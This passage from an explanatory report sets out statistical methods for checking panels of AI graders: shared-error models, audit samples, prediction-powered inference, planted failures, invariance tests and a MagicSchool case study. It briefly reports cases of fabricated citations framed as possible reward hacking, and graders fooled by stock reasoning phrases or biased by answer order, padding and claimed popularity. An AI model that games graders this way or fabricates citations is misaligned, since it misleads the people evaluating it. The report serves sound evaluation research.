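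The better rule works because the shared error produces a different pattern of votes from a correct verdict. When the graders are wrong about a good item, 5% of them pass it, but 30% pass a bad item. If the share were 5% in both cases, no rule could tell the items apart. The evaluator also has to know what each pattern means. Without labels, they would see three groups of items, and most people would assume that the group that 5% of graders passed was the worst.

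In experiments with six graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the Ising models had the following accuracy:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same W for good and bad items | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

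The gains of 7 to 8 points over the weighted vote are large. The models were fitted to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabeled items per task. The comparison doesn't include the best single grader, which has often matched or beaten a panel in other studies.

The approach needs more than three graders. Three graders can produce eight patterns of votes, which give seven independent frequencies. The simpler Ising model has 10 unknowns and the full one has 13, so many different solutions fit the same votes. Six graders give 63 independent frequencies, more than the full model's 43 unknowns.

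### A warning from medical testing

Medical statisticians have used similar methods for decades to estimate the accuracy of tests when nobody knows for certain who has a disease. In these latent-class models, the patient's true condition is hidden, like the true verdict in Dawid and Skene's method. The simplest models assume that the tests err independently.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) shows how the model works out accuracy from the associations between three tests, and concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests are dependent. The same problem can arise with three AI graders and 1,000 items, half of them good:

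| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which all three agree | 730 | 730 |
| Of these, items on which all three are wrong | 1 | 101 |
| Accuracy of each grader | 90% | 80% |

The graders could give the same verdicts in both cases, and the independence model would estimate 90% accuracy either way and fit the data perfectly. The model has seven unknowns (the share of good items and two error rates for each grader) to match seven frequencies, so a good fit provides almost no evidence about whether the errors are independent.

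Adding dependence to the model creates another difficulty. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that when the true condition is unknown, the estimated error rates depend on the kind of dependence the model assumes, and the data can hardly ever show which kind is right, according to a summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that two common kinds are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten or fewer tests. Most panels of AI graders have fewer than ten members.

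*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring dependence between the tests' errors generally caused little bias, even when an outside factor had a moderate effect on the tests. The size of the bias therefore depends on how strongly the errors are related, which is hard to measure without knowing the true answers.

In a follow-up study, Albert and Dodd added the true condition for a small percentage of cases and found that the choice of dependence model then made little difference to the estimated error rates.

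### Where the gains come from

The methods' reported gains are consistent with these limits, because better weights can improve a panel by reducing the influence of bad graders, without removing any error that all the graders share. In Zhao and colleagues' test with the two programs, the smallest Llama model had a loading of -0.01 on the quality factor, so CARE gave it almost no weight.

Shin and Sala's results help separate these effects because they include principal component analysis, a simpler method that weights graders by the single strongest pattern in their scores and doesn't model a separate bias. It achieved 79% of CARE's improvement over plain averaging on ASSET and 73% on Review-5K, but only 9% on Yelp, so modeling the other factors may have mattered much more there.

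Better weights also can't do much to correct scores on which all the graders agree. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, scores of 8, 8 and 8 always give 8. A model can lower that score only if it gives some graders negative weights, as in the example about length, or treats agreement as a possible sign of error, as the Ising model can. Both approaches are risky unless the evaluator has evidence that the graders share a particular bias.

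Statistical methods for removing shared errors without human labels are most promising for large panels of weak, varied graders with thousands of scored items, especially if a bias affects some graders much more than others. They are least promising for the common case of three strong models that make the same mistakes. Kohli found that even with nine strong graders, weights based on correlations helped on one dataset and lowered accuracy on another. An evaluator with a small panel would probably gain more from having people score a few dozen items than from using a more elaborate statistical model.

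## How should the scores on which graders agree be checked?

Under the three-way rule, when the graders' scores are close enough, the panel's average stands and nobody reviews the item. To estimate how often these averages are wrong, the evaluator can have people score a random sample of the agreed items, called an audit sample. A few hundred human scores are enough, even for thousands of items. Some other tests need no new human scores because they use outputs with known flaws or edits that shouldn't change a score.

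### The audit sample

1. The evaluator draws agreed items at random.
2. People score them blind. Mixing them with contested items in the same queue also hides the fact that the graders agreed.
3. The evaluator counts how many of the panel's scores are wrong.
4. The evaluator combines the result with the error rate for contested items:

overall error = share agreed × error among agreed + share contested × error among contested.

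Suppose a panel agrees on the scores for 8,000 of 10,000 items, and people audit 300 of those 8,000. If they find nine errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, or about 240 wrong scores among the agreed items. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4% to 5.6%, or about 110 to 450 wrong scores. If experts rule on the 2,000 contested items and are wrong on 5% of them, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 5% = 3.4%.

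Even if an audit of n items finds no errors, some may still exist. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Items audited | Upper bound if no errors turn up | Wrong scores this allows among 8,000 | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 760 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 240 | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 80 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 | Over 99.9% |

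An audit measures errors but corrects very few of them. Fixing the nine wrong scores would still leave about 231 among the 7,700 unaudited items. The nine are more useful for finding what causes the errors. If most of them involve the same misreading of the rubric, the evaluator can rewrite the rubric and rescore every affected item.

The auditors also make mistakes. If they are wrong on 5% of items, they will report about 15 errors in 300 items even when the panel is always right. If a second person rechecks only the reported errors, nobody rechecks the items on which the auditor and the panel agreed, which is the same flaw as in discrepant analysis. The second person should also recheck some of those items, without knowing which items are which.

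*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an audit in which the items that had skipped a second check were the least reliable. Software checked whether citations were real, and an AI grader re-examined only those that the software had not accepted. When the grader overruled the software and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases that a person checked. But of 20 citations that the software had accepted, and the grader had therefore never seen, only 12 were classified correctly. The sample is small, and one person supplied all the labels.

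### Why more AI graders can't do the audit

Another model would be a cheaper auditor, but it may repeat the panel's errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested AI validators on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences that tests knowledge of grammar. People judged 5.5% of the pairs to be faulty. A panel of AI validators flagged only 1.7% of all pairs and caught 11% of the faulty ones, while a single person caught 47%. The panel agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, but a validator that flagged nothing would have agreed on about 94.5%.

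*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends comparing at least two models to spot declining evaluation quality without immediate human review. This can reveal that one model has changed, but not that both are wrong. Google also recommends checking graders against experts using measures that correct for chance agreement, which would expose a lenient grader like the validators above.

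Increasing agreement among graders doesn't remove the need to audit the scores they agree on. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote rubrics to make them clearer, without using human labels. The five graders then agreed more with one another, but not more with people.

### Dividing the review budget

Suppose the evaluator can afford 500 human reviews and wants to estimate the error rate of the panel's own scores, before any corrections. For the most precise estimate, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

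W × √(p × (1 - p)),

where W is the group's share of all items and p is its expected error rate. If the evaluator expects errors in 3% of the 8,000 agreed items and 30% of the 2,000 contested ones, the formula gives 0.136 and 0.092. About 300 reviews should therefore go to agreed items and 200 to contested ones.

| Agreed items reviewed | Contested items reviewed | Standard error of the overall error rate |
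|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 1.1 points |
| 300 | 200 | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 400 | 1.4 points |
| 0 | 500 | Can't be calculated |

In the last row, the evaluator has a very good estimate of the error rate for contested items and none for agreed ones. Contested items add 0.2 × 30% = 6 percentage points to the overall error rate. Agreed items could add anywhere from 0 to 80 percentage points, so the reviews alone show only that the overall rate is between about 6% and 86%.

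Reviews also correct errors, and reviewing contested items corrects more of them. If reviewers are always right, 500 reviews of contested items would correct about 150 errors, while the 300-200 split would correct 69. The evaluator gives up 81 corrections to learn the error rate among agreed items. The tradeoff is smaller when the budget already covers every contested item, since adding a 300-item audit to 2,000 expert rulings increases the number of reviews by 15%.

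### Sampling some items more often

An audit can give some agreed items a higher chance of selection than others. If the evaluator suspects that the graders make more errors on long answers, people could score 10% of the long answers and 1% of the short ones. Each grading error found on a long answer then counts as 10 errors and each one on a short answer as 100, which keeps the estimate of total errors unbiased.

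*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses unequal sampling to study patterns in online discussions. For one pattern, labels from Claude Haiku showed a rise where human labels showed a fall. About 1,000 human labels were enough to tell which was right, provided people labeled the comments that most influenced the result, such as replies at unusual depths in a thread. Haiku's labels helped choose those comments, and the human labels corrected Haiku's errors.

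Choosing items for human labeling partly at random also protects the estimate when every grader fails at once. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that lets the evaluator stop collecting human labels at any time without invalidating the result. In one simulation, all the graders gave lower scores for higher quality on the same 8% or so of items, but the estimates remained valid because people labeled a random selection of items. Poor graders only increase the number of labels needed for a precise estimate.

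By contrast, *Metric Match* (2026) uses agreement between models to choose a representative set of items for people to label. It can beat random selection, but the proof relies on the assumption that models agree more with people on the groups of items where they agree more with one another. Errors that the models share can break this assumption, so the method is poorly suited to finding them.

### Correcting an average with a few human scores

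An evaluator often cares more about a model's average score than about any single item. Prediction-powered inference estimates this average from a large set of machine scores and a small, random set of human ones:

estimate = average panel score on the other items + average of (human score - panel score) on the human-scored items.

Suppose a panel passes 85% of a model's outputs. On a random 300 of them that people also score, the panel passes 84% and people pass 78%. The correction is -6 percentage points, so the estimated pass rate for all the outputs is 79%. If every grader is too lenient, the leniency raises both the 85% and the 84%, so it cancels out on average. The correction doesn't change individual scores, so an output that deserves a 4 but got an 8 from all three graders still has an 8.

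Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how many human labels this can save. With n human-scored items and N others, the variance of the estimate is

Var(panel score) / N + Var(panel score - human score) / n.

Machine scores are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term tiny. The second term depends on how closely the panel's scores follow the human scores. If they follow them poorly, the estimate can be worse than the human average alone, so the usual solution is to take a weighted average of the two. With the best weight and unlimited machine scores, n human labels give as precise an estimate as n / (1 - ρ²) human labels would alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine scores. For pass-or-fail scores, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better when people score a random sample and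 the method uses only the two sets of scores.

Their main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when a grader's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the answers of the model it grades. Such a grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes, and the grader's own mistakes can easily outnumber or hide them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a grader also gives 100 wrong verdicts. The grader's agreement with the truth is 90%, but its usefulness depends on where its mistakes fall:

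| Grader's 100 mistakes | ρ² | What 300 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| It fails 100 right answers | 0.44 | 540 labels |
| It fails 50 right answers and passes 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 374 labels |
| It passes all 100 wrong answers | No correlation | 300 labels |

The last grader passes everything, so it provides no information despite its 90% agreement. A grader with that agreement rate can also be biased by up to 10 points in either direction. Without human labels for each model, an evaluator couldn't safely rank two models whose true scores are less than 20 points apart.

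In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when strong models graded much weaker ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof holds regardless of their age and applies to any source of cheap verdicts, including a panel's majority vote. Adding graders helps only if it brings their combined verdict closer to the human scores, and shared errors prevent that.

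Savings can be larger when grading is easier than answering. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Checking an answer against a reference is often much easier than producing one, so an evaluator may save more on questions with reference answers than on an open research question.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each condition and measure, and says a grader isn't worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. At 0.2, adding the grader's scores makes 300 human labels as informative as at most 375 human labels alone. The evaluator should also adjust the grader's prompt on items outside the labeled set, because a prompt that fits the labeled items unusually well makes the correction too small.

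Thirty labels may be enough to correct an average, but they are too few to check for rare errors in the scores on which graders agree. If an audit of 30 items finds no errors, 760 of 8,000 scores could still be wrong, as the first table shows.

### Planted failures

An evaluator can also write outputs with known flaws and see whether the panel catches them. Litvak's test of AI peer review did this with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. People have to create and check the flaws only once, and the evaluator can then reuse them whenever a grader or rubric changes.

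The evaluator should count the planted failures that all the graders miss, as well as those each grader misses. Suppose three graders each miss 20 of 100 planted failures. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same 0.8 failures on average (0.2³ × 100). If all three miss the same 12, they share a blind spot that checking only their disagreements wouldn't reveal.

Planted failures test graders only on the flaws that someone thought to plant, and obvious flaws make a panel look better than it is. The planted failures also need to resemble real outputs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes comparing a grader with a simple predictor that sees only surface features. For example, if all the flawed answers are shorter than the good ones, a program that measures length could pass the test, so a grader's perfect score would not show that it can recognize the flaws.

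A grader may pass an answer because it contains a stock phrase that suggests careful reasoning. One planted failure that tests for this is such a phrase with no answer after it, which every grader should reject. DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes tests of Master-RM, a grader trained to resist such phrases. The training helped it resist the phrases but didn't improve its agreement with people, so passing this test isn't evidence of general accuracy.

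### Edits that should not change a score

An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the score, such as an answer's length, tone or position in the prompt. The whole panel should score both versions, and the evaluator should check how much the average changes. If padding raises an answer's scores from 6, 6 and 7 to 8, 8 and 9, the range is still 1, but the average has risen by two points.

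Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran 11 such tests on current graders that choose the better of two answers (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). Because a grader may change its verdict at random, they measured how much more often verdicts changed after an edit than when they sent the same prompt twice. If an edit changes 14% of verdicts and a repeat changes 4%, the excess is 10 percentage points. They called a grader biased if the 95% confidence interval for the excess lay entirely above 5 percentage points.

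| Edit | Biased decision models (of 8) | Biased 2026 language models (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 8 | 0 |
| Claiming that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| Naming a famous model as the author of the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
| Padding the better answer | 3 | 5 |

The newer language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized padding, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss the newer models' bias, because penalizing that answer looks like good judgment. Lukassen and colleagues recommend applying each change to the answer where it could cause a wrong judgment, or to each answer in turn.

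An emotional tone had the largest effect on decision models. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The language models were also sensitive to tone. However, the rewriting may have made some answers less clear, and Lukassen and colleagues didn't have people check whether the better answer was still better.

The same prompts tended to change the verdicts of both types of grader (correlation 0.95), so graders on a mixed panel could still change their verdicts together. Either the graders share a bias or the edits changed the quality of the answers to those prompts, and only human scores could show which.

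Other recent tests found more bias from the order of the answers. In tests by Yang and colleagues, swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12 to 15% for the MiniMax models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers and found that two graders in commercial use had strong position bias, even though their repeated scores had a reliability above 0.95. A grader can therefore be consistent because it makes the same mistake every time. Norman and colleagues found little bias toward longer answers, but they used only one rubric for that comparison.

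Averaging scores over both orders removes position bias, but most other biases have no simple fix. An invariance test can show that a score depends on something it shouldn't, but it can't reveal a false claim that every grader marks as true.

### Unanimous flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, checks its graders with planted failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 graders that each look for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, a response that mishandles a student's safety, or a text that ends abruptly. Analysts use the graders' flags to help decide how to change the products, while a separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

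Over six months, the graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. Most were false alarms; a second model did not confirm 94% of them. In one case, a vendor's update to the underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not gotten worse.

The company made three changes:

- Sixteen of the graders now run three to five times on a case, with the same model and rubric, and raise a flag only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost down. The other five graders run once.
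- The team chose a model for each grader, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4.
- For most graders, it rewrote the rubric to reserve a fail for clear and serious problems.

The team tested the old and new versions on 2,482 artificial cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

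The new graders also caught all 570 planted serious failures, which people had reviewed to make sure they were unambiguous. This is good evidence that the changes removed false alarms without making the graders miss the most obvious failures. The evidence is weaker for graders tested on fewer planted failures. With only 12, a perfect result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

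The design can't show how many moderate failures the graders miss. If the five runs were independent and each had an 80% chance of failing a moderately bad response, all five would fail it only 33% of the time. The system records split cases at a lower priority, but a response that passes on the first run may leave no sign of a problem. Repeated runs of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring them to agree does little to correct the model's consistent errors.

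The comparison has other limits, which Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge. They made the changes at the same time, so nobody knows how much the repeated runs contributed. They chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the improvement. They checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand, which may explain some of the rise from 24 to 43 confirmed failures.

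People checked the flags but not a random sample of the 2,410 cases that had no flag after the changes. Auditing a random 300 of those cases would add a modest amount of work. If the audit found no missed failures, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the 2,410 cases contained no more than about 24. Real conversations would need a much larger audit because serious failures are rarer in them. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in every million responses, and to rule out a higher rate with the same confidence, people would have to check about 3,000 responses without finding a failure.
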